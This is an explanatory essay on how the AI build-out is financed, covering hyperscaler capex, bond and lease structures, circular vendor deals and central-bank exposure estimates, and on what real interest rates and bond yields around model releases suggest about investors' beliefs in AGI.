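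In its September 2025 technology report, the consultancy Bain estimated that meeting the demand for computing expected by 2030 would take $500 billion of capex a year. Based on the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably spend on capex, it concluded that they would need $2 trillion of annual revenue to support this. Bain expected them to fall $800 billion short even if customers moved their own computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts calculated that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely.

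Revenue has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS took in $46.0 billion, Microsoft's cloud platform Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. That is about $440 billion a year, 56% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic's latest annualised revenues add up to about $131 billion. Adding these to the cloud revenue gives roughly $570 billion, but this total counts some money twice because the labs pay the cloud providers for computing. It also includes ordinary cloud storage and software that companies would buy without AI, and leaves out Microsoft's office software and Meta's advertising, where AI helps to increase sales.

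JPMorgan's $650 billion therefore looks more attainable than it did in 2025, but companies are also investing more than forecasters then expected. In 2026 the four largest spenders alone will exceed the $500 billion a year that Bain projected for 2030. Their third-quarter capex was 43% of their combined revenue from all their businesses, compared with the 25% that Bain considered sustainable. A company can exceed such a ratio for some years while it expands, provided that revenue eventually catches up.

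The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose 65% goes on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 20. To meet the payback condition with a 10% return, the companies would need to earn about $139 billion a year from this investment after running costs. If the servers last only three years, they would need $221 billion. If the three cloud businesses grow by another 56% over the next year, they would add about $245 billion of yearly revenue. That would leave $106 billion for running costs if the servers last six years, but only $24 billion if they last three, which would almost certainly be too little.

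This test is lenient about growth, since 56% is harder to repeat from a larger base, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by a little over 40% in 2027. But it is strict about spending, because it requires the cloud businesses to justify Meta's data centres and Amazon's warehouses as well as their own equipment. Some cloud customers are AI labs that pay with investors' money, so cloud revenue can grow for a while even if the people who use AI are not yet paying enough to support it. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come from business customers, up 73%, but Microsoft will collect all of it only if those customers can pay.

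### When investors reward spending

A larger spending plan should raise a company's share price if investors expect the new assets to earn more than the return they require. Suppose a company spends another $10 billion and investors require a return of 10% a year. If they expect the investment to earn 15% a year indefinitely, the assets are worth $15 billion and the company gains $5 billion of value. If they expect 5%, the company loses $5 billion of value.

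| Date | Company | Spending plan | Shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Alphabet | Raised | Rose | Sales above forecasts |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Raised | Dipped | Sales above forecasts, free cash flow negative |
| 22 October 2026 | Meta | Bottom of range raised by $5 billion | Down 7% | Sales above forecasts, $9.9 billion legal charge |
| 28 October 2026 | Microsoft | Cut by $5 billion | Up over 3% after hours | Azure growth of 48% |
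| 29 October 2026 | Alphabet | Unchanged | Down 12.6% | Weak growth in Search |
| 29 October 2026 | Amazon | Unchanged | Down 7% after hours | Cautious sales forecast |

In 2025 investors were willing to pay for more spending. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rises on Sales Beat Fueled by Google Cloud Unit Growth* (2025) reports that Alphabet's shares rose even though it planned to spend more than expected. Nine months later, the company again beat sales forecasts and raised its spending plan, but its shares dipped. Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026) attributes the dip to heavy AI spending, which had turned free cash flow negative. The good news was much the same on both occasions, and the main difference was whether Alphabet could pay for the plan out of its own earnings.

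Share-price moves in October 2026 were consistent with this. Shares fell at the three companies with negative free cash flow and rose at Microsoft, whose cash capex was 14% below analysts' forecasts. But Microsoft also beat forecasts for revenue and profit, and *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the rise to those results. Meta declined to give a figure for 2027 and said it would keep "investing aggressively", so its shareholders may have been reacting more to its undisclosed spending plans than to an extra $5 billion. Amazon's results outside its cloud business had disappointed investors.

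Alphabet's fall on 29 October was too large to be explained by its 2026 spending alone. Intraday estimates put the loss of market value between $480 billion and $511 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and Gerut reported that it may spend $300 billion in 2027. Spending would account for the whole fall only if investors had decided overnight that both years' spending was worthless, even though Google Cloud's revenue had just doubled.

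A small drop in investors' expectations for Search could have lowered Alphabet's value by as much. Search grew by 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors fear that AI is taking its customers. If a business's cash flow grows by 5% a year forever and investors require a 10% return, lowering the expected growth to 4.5% cuts its value by 9%. Alphabet's shareholders were probably worried both that AI would cost too much and that it would work well enough to replace Google's most profitable product.

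## How debt, leases and circular deals pay for the build-out

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. They can cover such a gap from savings or by selling shares, as Alphabet did in June, but they increasingly borrow. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found strong cash flows had limited hyperscalers' need for debt until 2026.

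Lenders financing the AI build-out care mainly about whether the borrower can repay, because they receive only the agreed interest even if AGI arrives. A shareholder, by contrast, might accept a 97% chance of disappointment for a small chance of an enormous gain.

### What the companies are borrowing

Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects these sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, which are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe.

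By the Fed's measure, which covers all kinds of borrowers, including chipmakers and data-centre developers, debt sales tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such borrowers now account for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issue, up from less than 6% in 2023. The $680 billion excludes some privately placed loans.

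Between 29 October and 5 November alone, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion plus €15 billion. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) gives the interest rates on some of the bonds and the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debt.

| Company | Interest on notes due in 2046 | Price of insuring $10 million of debt for five years, 30 November | Implied chance of default within five years |
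|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.15% | — | — |
| Meta | 7.35% | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | $156,000, plus $100,000 a year | About 10% |
| Oracle | 8.65% | $1 million, plus $100,000 a year | About 25% |
| CoreWeave | — | $2.3 million, plus $500,000 a year | About 65% |

The last column gives the odds of default at which an insurance buyer's expected payments equal the expected payout, assuming lenders recover 40% of their money after a default. These figures probably overstate the true odds, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk.

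Oracle pays $250 million a year more in interest than Microsoft on every $10 billion it borrows until 2046. Moltzen puts Oracle's capital spending at $28.5 billion, which exceeds its operating cash flow of $23.1 billion, and Oracle is building partly for OpenAI, which loses money. In July 2024, investors were so relaxed about Oracle that a buyer of insurance against its default received $260,000 up front instead of paying $1 million. CoreWeave also depends on OpenAI but, unlike Oracle, has no older software business to fall back on.

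The hyperscalers as a group look stronger. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion, according to 中财网. This comparison makes them look stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, one of the main costs of the build-out. They also have little old debt to replace soon, with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon due to repay only $9.5 billion of bonds in the first half of 2027. New borrowing matters far more, as the bank BNP Paribas expects hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*.

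### Meta's Hyperion campus

Bonds that a company sells in its own name appear on its balance sheet as debt. Meta financed Hyperion, a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, without putting the debt on its balance sheet.

A joint venture owns the campus. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. A company on Blue Owl's side borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds rated A+. The bonds yielded 6.58%, or nearly $1.8 billion a year. Meta promised to rent the whole campus once it is finished, and that rent will pay the bondholders.

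Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend it, and four years of rent would not repay the bonds. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Meta's guarantees at $28 billion.

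American accounting rules keep these obligations off Meta's balance sheet. A company adds another company's debt to its own only if it controls that company, and Meta does not control the venture. A tenant records a lease only when it can start using the property, and then counts only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay. It records a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay, and Meta considers that unlikely.

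Under that last rule, a tenant can leave a large expected cost unrecorded. If it guarantees that a building will be worth at least $80, and sees a 30% chance of leaving when the building is worth $40, the guarantee has an expected cost of $12. The tenant records nothing because a 30% chance does not count as probable.

The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". They replace a large purchase today with years of operating expenses, so they also make free cash flow look better. If Meta had built Hyperion itself, its free cash flow would have fallen by $27 billion during construction. By renting, it spreads the cost over the years it uses the campus. An investor who compares hyperscalers by capex alone will underestimate spending by the ones that rent the most.

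The arrangement also transfers some risk from Meta, which can leave without owing decades of rent, to Blue Owl and the bondholders, who bear any loss the guarantee does not cover. By March 2026, other companies were adopting similar vehicles for chips and property, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

### Promises that help others borrow

Hyperscalers and labs also sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for a minimum amount of computing power, electricity or equipment even if they do not use it. A developer with a contract for $1 billion a year over ten years can borrow against $10 billion of future revenue. The customer records no debt, because it has not yet received anything.

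Smaller companies often borrow against their chips. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as collateral. Such a loan is safer for the lender if the borrower repays it faster than the chips lose value. A company that borrows $80 to buy $100 of chips and repays $20 a year will owe $40 after two years. If it then loses its main customer and defaults, and the chips sell for $30, the lender loses $10.

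According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed's report describes how chipmakers sometimes guarantee the resale value of their chips so that weaker customers can borrow to buy them. If the chipmaker in the example had guaranteed $40, it would pay the missing $10. Such a guarantee is likely to cost the chipmaker most when demand for AI chips is weak, which is also when its own sales would be falling.

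On 17 August, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent at a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. That maximum is more than Nvidia's sales in a single quarter, but Nvidia must pay only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses certain payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

### More than $3 trillion, or more than $4 trillion

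In November 2026, three central banks published totals for commitments like these. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the ECB's total, and *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the Bank of England's.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
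| Fed | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and existing debt | Just over $4 trillion |

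Anthropic probably accounts for much of the gap between the Fed's and the ECB's totals. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Adding the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic had promised by November gives about $4.1 trillion. The match with the ECB's total is only approximate, because Anthropic's figure is more recent than the others and the central banks used different methods. The Bank of England reached a similar total, but it included existing debt and left out the chipmakers and Anthropic.

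The rebuilt total consists of $1.14 trillion of leases that have not begun, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Guarantees make up only about 4% of the total, or 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late for the mid-year filings. Most of the rest is the companies' own leases and orders, which will give them buildings, electricity or chips. Some of these commitments have little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts, the largest single item, include content as well as equipment and energy.

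These totals are much larger than the likely losses. They add up payments due over many years without discounting them. At a discount rate of 6%, $100 billion of rent spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $65 billion today. The Fed warned that its figure was "not directly comparable" with the seven companies' recorded debt, which it expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

Counting several companies in the same supply chain also inflates the total. Anthropic might promise to pay a cloud company, which promises to buy chips from Nvidia, which promises to buy memory from its suppliers. All these promises depend on the same demand for Anthropic's models. But none of the three totals includes the commitments of OpenAI or of the smaller data-centre companies, which are among the most likely to break their promises.

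### How a circular deal works

A supplier can also create demand for its products by investing in its customers, an arrangement known as circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a tenth of a lab, giving the lab a post-money valuation of $100 billion. The lab spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. A year later, other investors value the lab's existing shares at $150 billion, but the lab eventually fails.

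| Event | Chipmaker's cash | Chipmaker's revenue | Chipmaker's pre-tax profit | Lab's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker invests | −$10 billion | — | — | $100 billion |
| Lab buys chips | +$7 billion | +$10 billion | +$7 billion | $100 billion |
| Others invest at a higher price | — | — | +$5 billion | $150 billion |
| Lab fails | — | — | −$15 billion | Zero |
| Overall | −$3 billion | +$10 billion | −$3 billion | |

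Before the lab fails, the chipmaker has reported $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than when it started. In effect, it has traded chips that cost $3 billion to make for a tenth of the lab. That may be an excellent trade, but shareholders could easily mistake it for ordinary sales. If they expected the $7 billion of profit from the chips to recur every year and valued it at a multiple of 25, they would add $175 billion to the chipmaker's market value.

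The lab also benefits because it can train a larger model, which may bring in customers and justify a higher valuation in its next round. The ECB warned that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both sides, because the demand a company reports depends partly on financing it provides.

Amazon and Alphabet have recorded gains like the $5 billion in the example. The ECB's report attributes "other income" at both companies to the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic, which also buys computing power from them. A large gain, such as Amazon's $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, can make the next year's results look poor by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, the operating profit of Amazon's cloud business rose 55% to $17.8 billion, but Amazon's total net income fell 2.4%. Amazon attributed the decline to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025, according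 to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Grogan had criticised the reliance on Amazon's own estimates of such stakes, but since Anthropic's listing, investors can check their value against a market price. They can also see when the gains reverse. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20%, a $60 billion stake would lose $12 billion in value, more than half of Amazon's third-quarter net income.

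### When vendor finance is sound

Many manufacturers help their customers pay, as carmakers do when they lend to drivers and aircraft makers sometimes do when they finance airlines. Such lending causes no trouble as long as the customer earns enough from the product to repay it. Telecom equipment makers lost heavily around 2000 because their customers did not earn enough to repay them. A circular deal can also help meet real demand sooner, when a chipmaker's money lets a lab serve customers who are already waiting.

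The best evidence of real demand would be customers paying the labs enough to cover their computing bills without new money from suppliers. Anthropic, which had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, has come closer to this than OpenAI, which still has large operating losses.

Cloud companies could also show how much of their growth comes from customers they have not invested in. OpenAI supplied only about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, which is fairly reassuring. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were "gobbling up" new AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them. That suggests the chips are in use, but Anthropic is one of those customers, and without a breakdown investors cannot tell how much of the demand Amazon helped to finance. Rents for older chips would also be useful evidence, especially if they held up after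 the current shortage ended.

### How disappointment would spread

If AI revenue fell short, the weakest companies would probably struggle first. Investors would become less willing to fund loss-making labs, which might then miss rent payments to data-centre companies. Those companies need the rent to repay their own lenders. Large companies that had guaranteed the rent or the value of the chips would have to cover part of the shortfall.

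The ECB expects that the full debt behind the build-out, including commitments that accounting rules now keep off the books, would then gradually appear on companies' balance sheets. A company must record a lease when the lease starts, even if demand has weakened since it signed, and must record a guarantee as a liability once payment is probable. For example, a company with $100 billion of debt and $100 billion of yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation owes one year's earnings. If it had to record another $150 billion of debt while its earnings fell by 20%, it would owe more than three years' earnings.

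Rating agencies might respond by lowering the company's credit rating, which would raise the interest it pays on its next bonds. Hyperscalers often have ratings of AA- or higher, but the ECB warned in August that these ratings may rely on assumptions about revenue growth that will not last. A hyperscaler that found borrowing expensive could cut its capex, which would reduce chipmakers' sales almost immediately.

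The first investors to lose money would probably be the buyers of the riskier debt: high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank. If a fund's investors asked for their money back, it might have to sell whatever it could, including bonds unrelated to AI. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, reported that the ECB was concerned a fall in technology shares could spread to credit markets in this way. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that sell-offs could be worse because it is hard to know who holds the risk. Investors who cannot tell which funds are damaged may withdraw from safe ones too.

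Banks are less directly at risk, but the largest American ones have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in this financing. Much of that is presumably lending to strong companies, and the Fed still considers the banking system sound. The ECB judged that a fall in AI asset prices would do little direct harm to euro area banks but could affect them through the funds and insurers they deal with.

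The ECB warned that even if AI transforms the world economy, a credit-financed boom could leave too many data centres and impose losses on lenders, according to 潇湘's *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026). For example, a lab might build AGI with a cheaper method, or after the company that leases it data centres had gone bankrupt. The lab's shareholders could then become rich while the people who financed those data centres lost money.

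### The comparison with subprime lending

Six authors at the ECB compared AI borrowing with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks financed large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit. They listed five similarities: debt-like promises that companies do not record as debt, revenue that returns to whoever financed it, credit ratings that investors may not trust, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside banks.

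The similarity is closest for promises that companies leave off their books. Citigroup had set up investment vehicles whose assets it kept off its balance sheet. In December 2007 it moved $49 billion of those assets onto its balance sheet so that the vehicles would not have to sell them cheaply. A hyperscaler might likewise rescue a joint venture to protect its reputation or keep its data centres running, even if its contract did not require it to.

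Circular revenue has no obvious counterpart in mortgage lending and is more like telecom vendor finance. AI loans may be riskier than mortgages in one respect, because a chip may be obsolete before a long loan ends, while a house usually outlasts its mortgage. Hyperion's bonds are safer in this respect because they paid for buildings and power equipment, not chips.

In May 2026 the ECB put American private credit at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. But subprime mortgages were then equal to 10.9% of the American economy, roughly twice private credit's share today, Ara reported. The comparison includes all private credit, much of it unrelated to AI, and excludes the bonds that hyperscalers sell to the public.

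The borrowers also differ, since subprime borrowers were households with little income to spare, while Amazon and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses. CoreWeave is closer to a subprime borrower, as the high price of insuring its debt suggests, but it is a small part of the market.

Funding matters even more, because many investors in 2007 had bought mortgage debt with money they had to repay within weeks or months. When their lenders refused to renew the loans, they had to sell at once, which pushed prices down and caused more forced sales. The ECB noted that private credit funds borrow relatively little and raise most of their money for long periods. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous, so losses there would probably emerge over years, as Meta decided whether to renew its leases.

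## What interest rates say about AGI

Lenders to the American government worry much less about default than lenders to data centres do, so the interest they accept depends more on how much they value having money later. If they expected AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save. Government bond yields might therefore reflect what investors believe about AGI.

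The useful figure is the real interest rate, the interest rate minus expected inflation. Investors can read it from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A TIPS yield of 2% means the lender's purchasing power grows by about 2% a year.

### Why bonds may be clearer than shares

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives several reasons not to rely on share prices. Shareholders in the lab that builds AGI may collect little of the gain, and the lab may not be listed. Fear of extinction would lower share prices while hopes of growth might raise them, so the two could cancel out.

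Good news about growth can lower share prices, because it also raises the discount rate. Suppose the average company will pay a dividend of $5 per share next year, its dividends grow by 2% a year, and investors discount them at 7%. A share is worth $5 / (0.07 − 0.02), or $100. If expected growth rises to 3% and the discount rate to 8%, the price stays at $100. If the discount rate rises to 9% instead, the price falls to about $83.

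Investors can price an inflation-protected government bond without forecasting profits. A promise of $100 in 30 years, in today's purchasing power, costs about $55 at a real interest rate of 2% and $23 at 5%. Unless investors doubt that the government will pay, the price changes only when they value future money differently. Expectations of either prosperity or extinction would raise the rate, so an investor could not tell from a high rate which to expect.

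### The interest-rate rule

A lender gives up spending today in return for more spending later. The interest has to compensate for everything that makes a later dollar less valuable to the lender.

People are impatient, so they want some interest even if nothing else changes. They also get less from an extra dollar as they become richer. Economists usually assume that each 1% rise in a person's consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about γ%, where γ (gamma) measures aversion to uneven consumption. If consumption will grow by 2% over the next year and γ is 1, next year's dollar is worth about 2% less than today's. A 1% chance of extinction before then lowers its value by another 1%, because nobody would be alive to spend the money.

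Uncertainty about future consumption has the opposite effect, lowering interest rates because people save more as a precaution. Suppose γ is 2 and someone who consumes $100 this year is equally likely to consume $110 or $91 next year. An extra dollar next year would be worth about 0.83 times as much as one today in the good case and 1.21 times as much in the bad case. The average is 1.02, so a safe dollar next year is worth about 2% more than if consumption were sure to stay at $100.

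Putting these together gives the rule:

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. The table assumes that impatience adds 1% to r and that growth typically differs from its forecast by two percentage points, or by ten in the high-uncertainty row.

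| Case | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% growth, 1% yearly extinction risk | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% growth | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| 10% growth, high uncertainty | 10.5% | 19.0% |

Investors who were sure of 10% growth would demand real rates far above anything the United States has seen in recent decades. But a small chance of such growth would barely change rates. If γ is 1 and there is a 3% chance that growth will be 10% a year for the next 30 years instead of 2%, the 30-year real rate would rise by about 0.09 percentage points. A 10% chance would add about 0.3 points, and a 50% chance about 2 points.

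The effect is small because an extra dollar would matter little to people who had already become rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on futures without AGI. A lab's share price depends mostly on futures with AGI, as in the earlier worked example, where a 3% chance of AGI accounted for nearly all of the price. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against a widespread, confident belief in AGI, but they are compatible with investors paying a lot for a small chance of it.

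### The case that investors do not expect AGI soon

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They assumed that such AI would either raise economic growth to 30% a year or cause human extinction. At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, which they thought was far too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

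To estimate how high the rate should have been, they used the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for when transformative AI would arrive, which started at 2% a year and rose to 4%. They assumed growth of 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived and a 15% chance that it would then cause extinction. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. They put more weight on the difference of about three percentage points than on either level, because such simple models tend to predict rates that are too high.

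| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In the model, the predicted interest rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out well. It rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance that AI causes extinction goes from zero to 100%. Savings would be nearly worthless in either case, so the rate rises by roughly the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives.

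Chow and colleagues concluded that if financial markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect all available information, transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years. If it was likely, investors were making an enormous mistake, and anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting that interest rates would rise. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. They leaned towards market efficiency but said forecasters should consider their argument alongside other models.

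In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues tested whether real rates rise with expected growth. They used professional forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years, along with yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and corrected the yields for the risk of government default. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average.

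This supports the claim that real rates rise with expected growth better than it supports using the rule as a precise gauge. Changes in growth forecasts explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates. At half a point per point of growth, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to the real rate, half the increase shown in the table for γ = 1. No country in the data expected growth near 30%, so the prediction for transformative AI extends the pattern far beyond the evidence.

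There is even less evidence on extinction risk, because nobody can compare interest rates before and after a measured change in it. The paper relies on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but not that bond investors notice a small change in extinction risk.

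### Would anyone make the bet?

Prices are efficient only if someone can profit from correcting them when they are wrong. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that an investor who expects transformative AI soon can't do this, because by the time the bet paid off, the investor would be either dead or so rich that the profit wouldn't matter. Such an investor would do better to spend the money now, but one person's extra spending is too small to move interest rates.

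A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* raised a related problem. Trading firms pay analysts to find mispriced shares, but none pays them to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to save.

Chow and colleagues had partly answered this in their original post. A bet on higher rates can pay off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen years before transformative AI arrives. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had sold it short would profit while money was still useful. The bet fails if transformative AI arrives too suddenly for other investors to react. It can also fail if rates fall first and the investor runs out of money, much as Aschenbrenner's fund had to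 sell before his forecasts could come true.

The objection is therefore strongest against using interest rates to measure the risk of sudden extinction. It is weaker against using them to measure a gradual rise in growth, because investors would have time to profit and companies would have a reason to borrow more.

### Why real rates rose

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. That was still within the historical range. He thought it ruled out a strong belief in 30% growth any time soon but gave little indication of whether growth might reach 5%. He thought most of the rise since the pandemic probably came from central banks' efforts to curb inflation, and some from companies borrowing to build data centres.

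In September he told Roytburg that real rates had risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and again attributed part of the rise to hyperscalers' capital spending, which was running at about 2% of American output. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth should add about a point to real rates. He expects the next five years to resemble "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", but he doesn't expect the explosive growth that some people in the industry predict.

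The 30-year real rate rose by about 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. His own 2023 model would predict roughly that rise if investors went from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance within two decades. AI could therefore explain the whole rise, but ordinary causes could too.

Some of the increase came before ChatGPT had much effect. The 30-year real rate climbed from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, a rise that Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, says real rates also rose during the 1990s productivity boom, from a higher starting point than today's. A rise can therefore accompany a technology boom that falls well short of AGI.

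Borrowing to build data centres could raise interest rates even if bond investors thought the companies building them were wrong about AI, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars compete with other borrowers for savings. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) found that weaker investment in housing was offsetting this pressure for now. It also noted that people who had grown richer were spending more, which pushes rates up.

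The increase extends beyond the United States. Haver Analytics reports Federal Reserve estimates of the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy, for eleven advanced economies. All eleven were above their 2019 levels, including Japan's, where few companies are spending on AI the way American hyperscalers are. This suggests causes that many countries share, though American borrowing can also raise rates abroad because investors move money across borders.

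Policymakers disagree about the neutral rate too. Fed governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise it by increasing the demand for capital and making households less inclined to save. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the neutral rate down strongly. Because so many factors affect the real rate, its level is a poor way to detect a modest change in beliefs about AI.

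### What bond yields did around model releases

Economists can remove some of these influences by looking at how yields changed around specific AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If a release made investors expect faster growth, real yields should have risen under the interest-rate rule.

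Treasury yields fell rather than rose around AI model releases. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

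To separate good news about the pace of AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. More than 1,900 people had answered its question about when the first general AI system would appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 dates when the forecast moved earlier.

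Other news could have moved yields on the same days, so the paper tested how easily chance could produce such declines. One test measured yields around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. The other kept the release dates but shifted the bond data forwards or backwards in time. It could use only 22 of the 30 dates because it needed many months of later data.

The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value of 0.04 means that a result at least this extreme would appear about 4% of the time if releases had no effect and the test's other assumptions held.

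| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier, shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later, shifted data | 1.000 | 1.000 |

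The evidence is good for the shorter window and for releases that brought good news. It is much weaker for the claim that yields stay down for six weeks after releases in general, because longer windows include more unrelated events and often overlap. The direction of the result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, including one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. It also stayed the same when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

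Yields fell around releases, but real rates rose overall because other events pushed yields up over the same years. The study measures how yields moved near releases compared with other dates.

### From yields to beliefs

The interest-rate rule can be used to estimate what change in beliefs would explain a fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that the real rates implied by TIPS prices for periods starting ten years ahead fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. With γ at 2, a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth would explain this (2 × 0.049 = 0.098). So would a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

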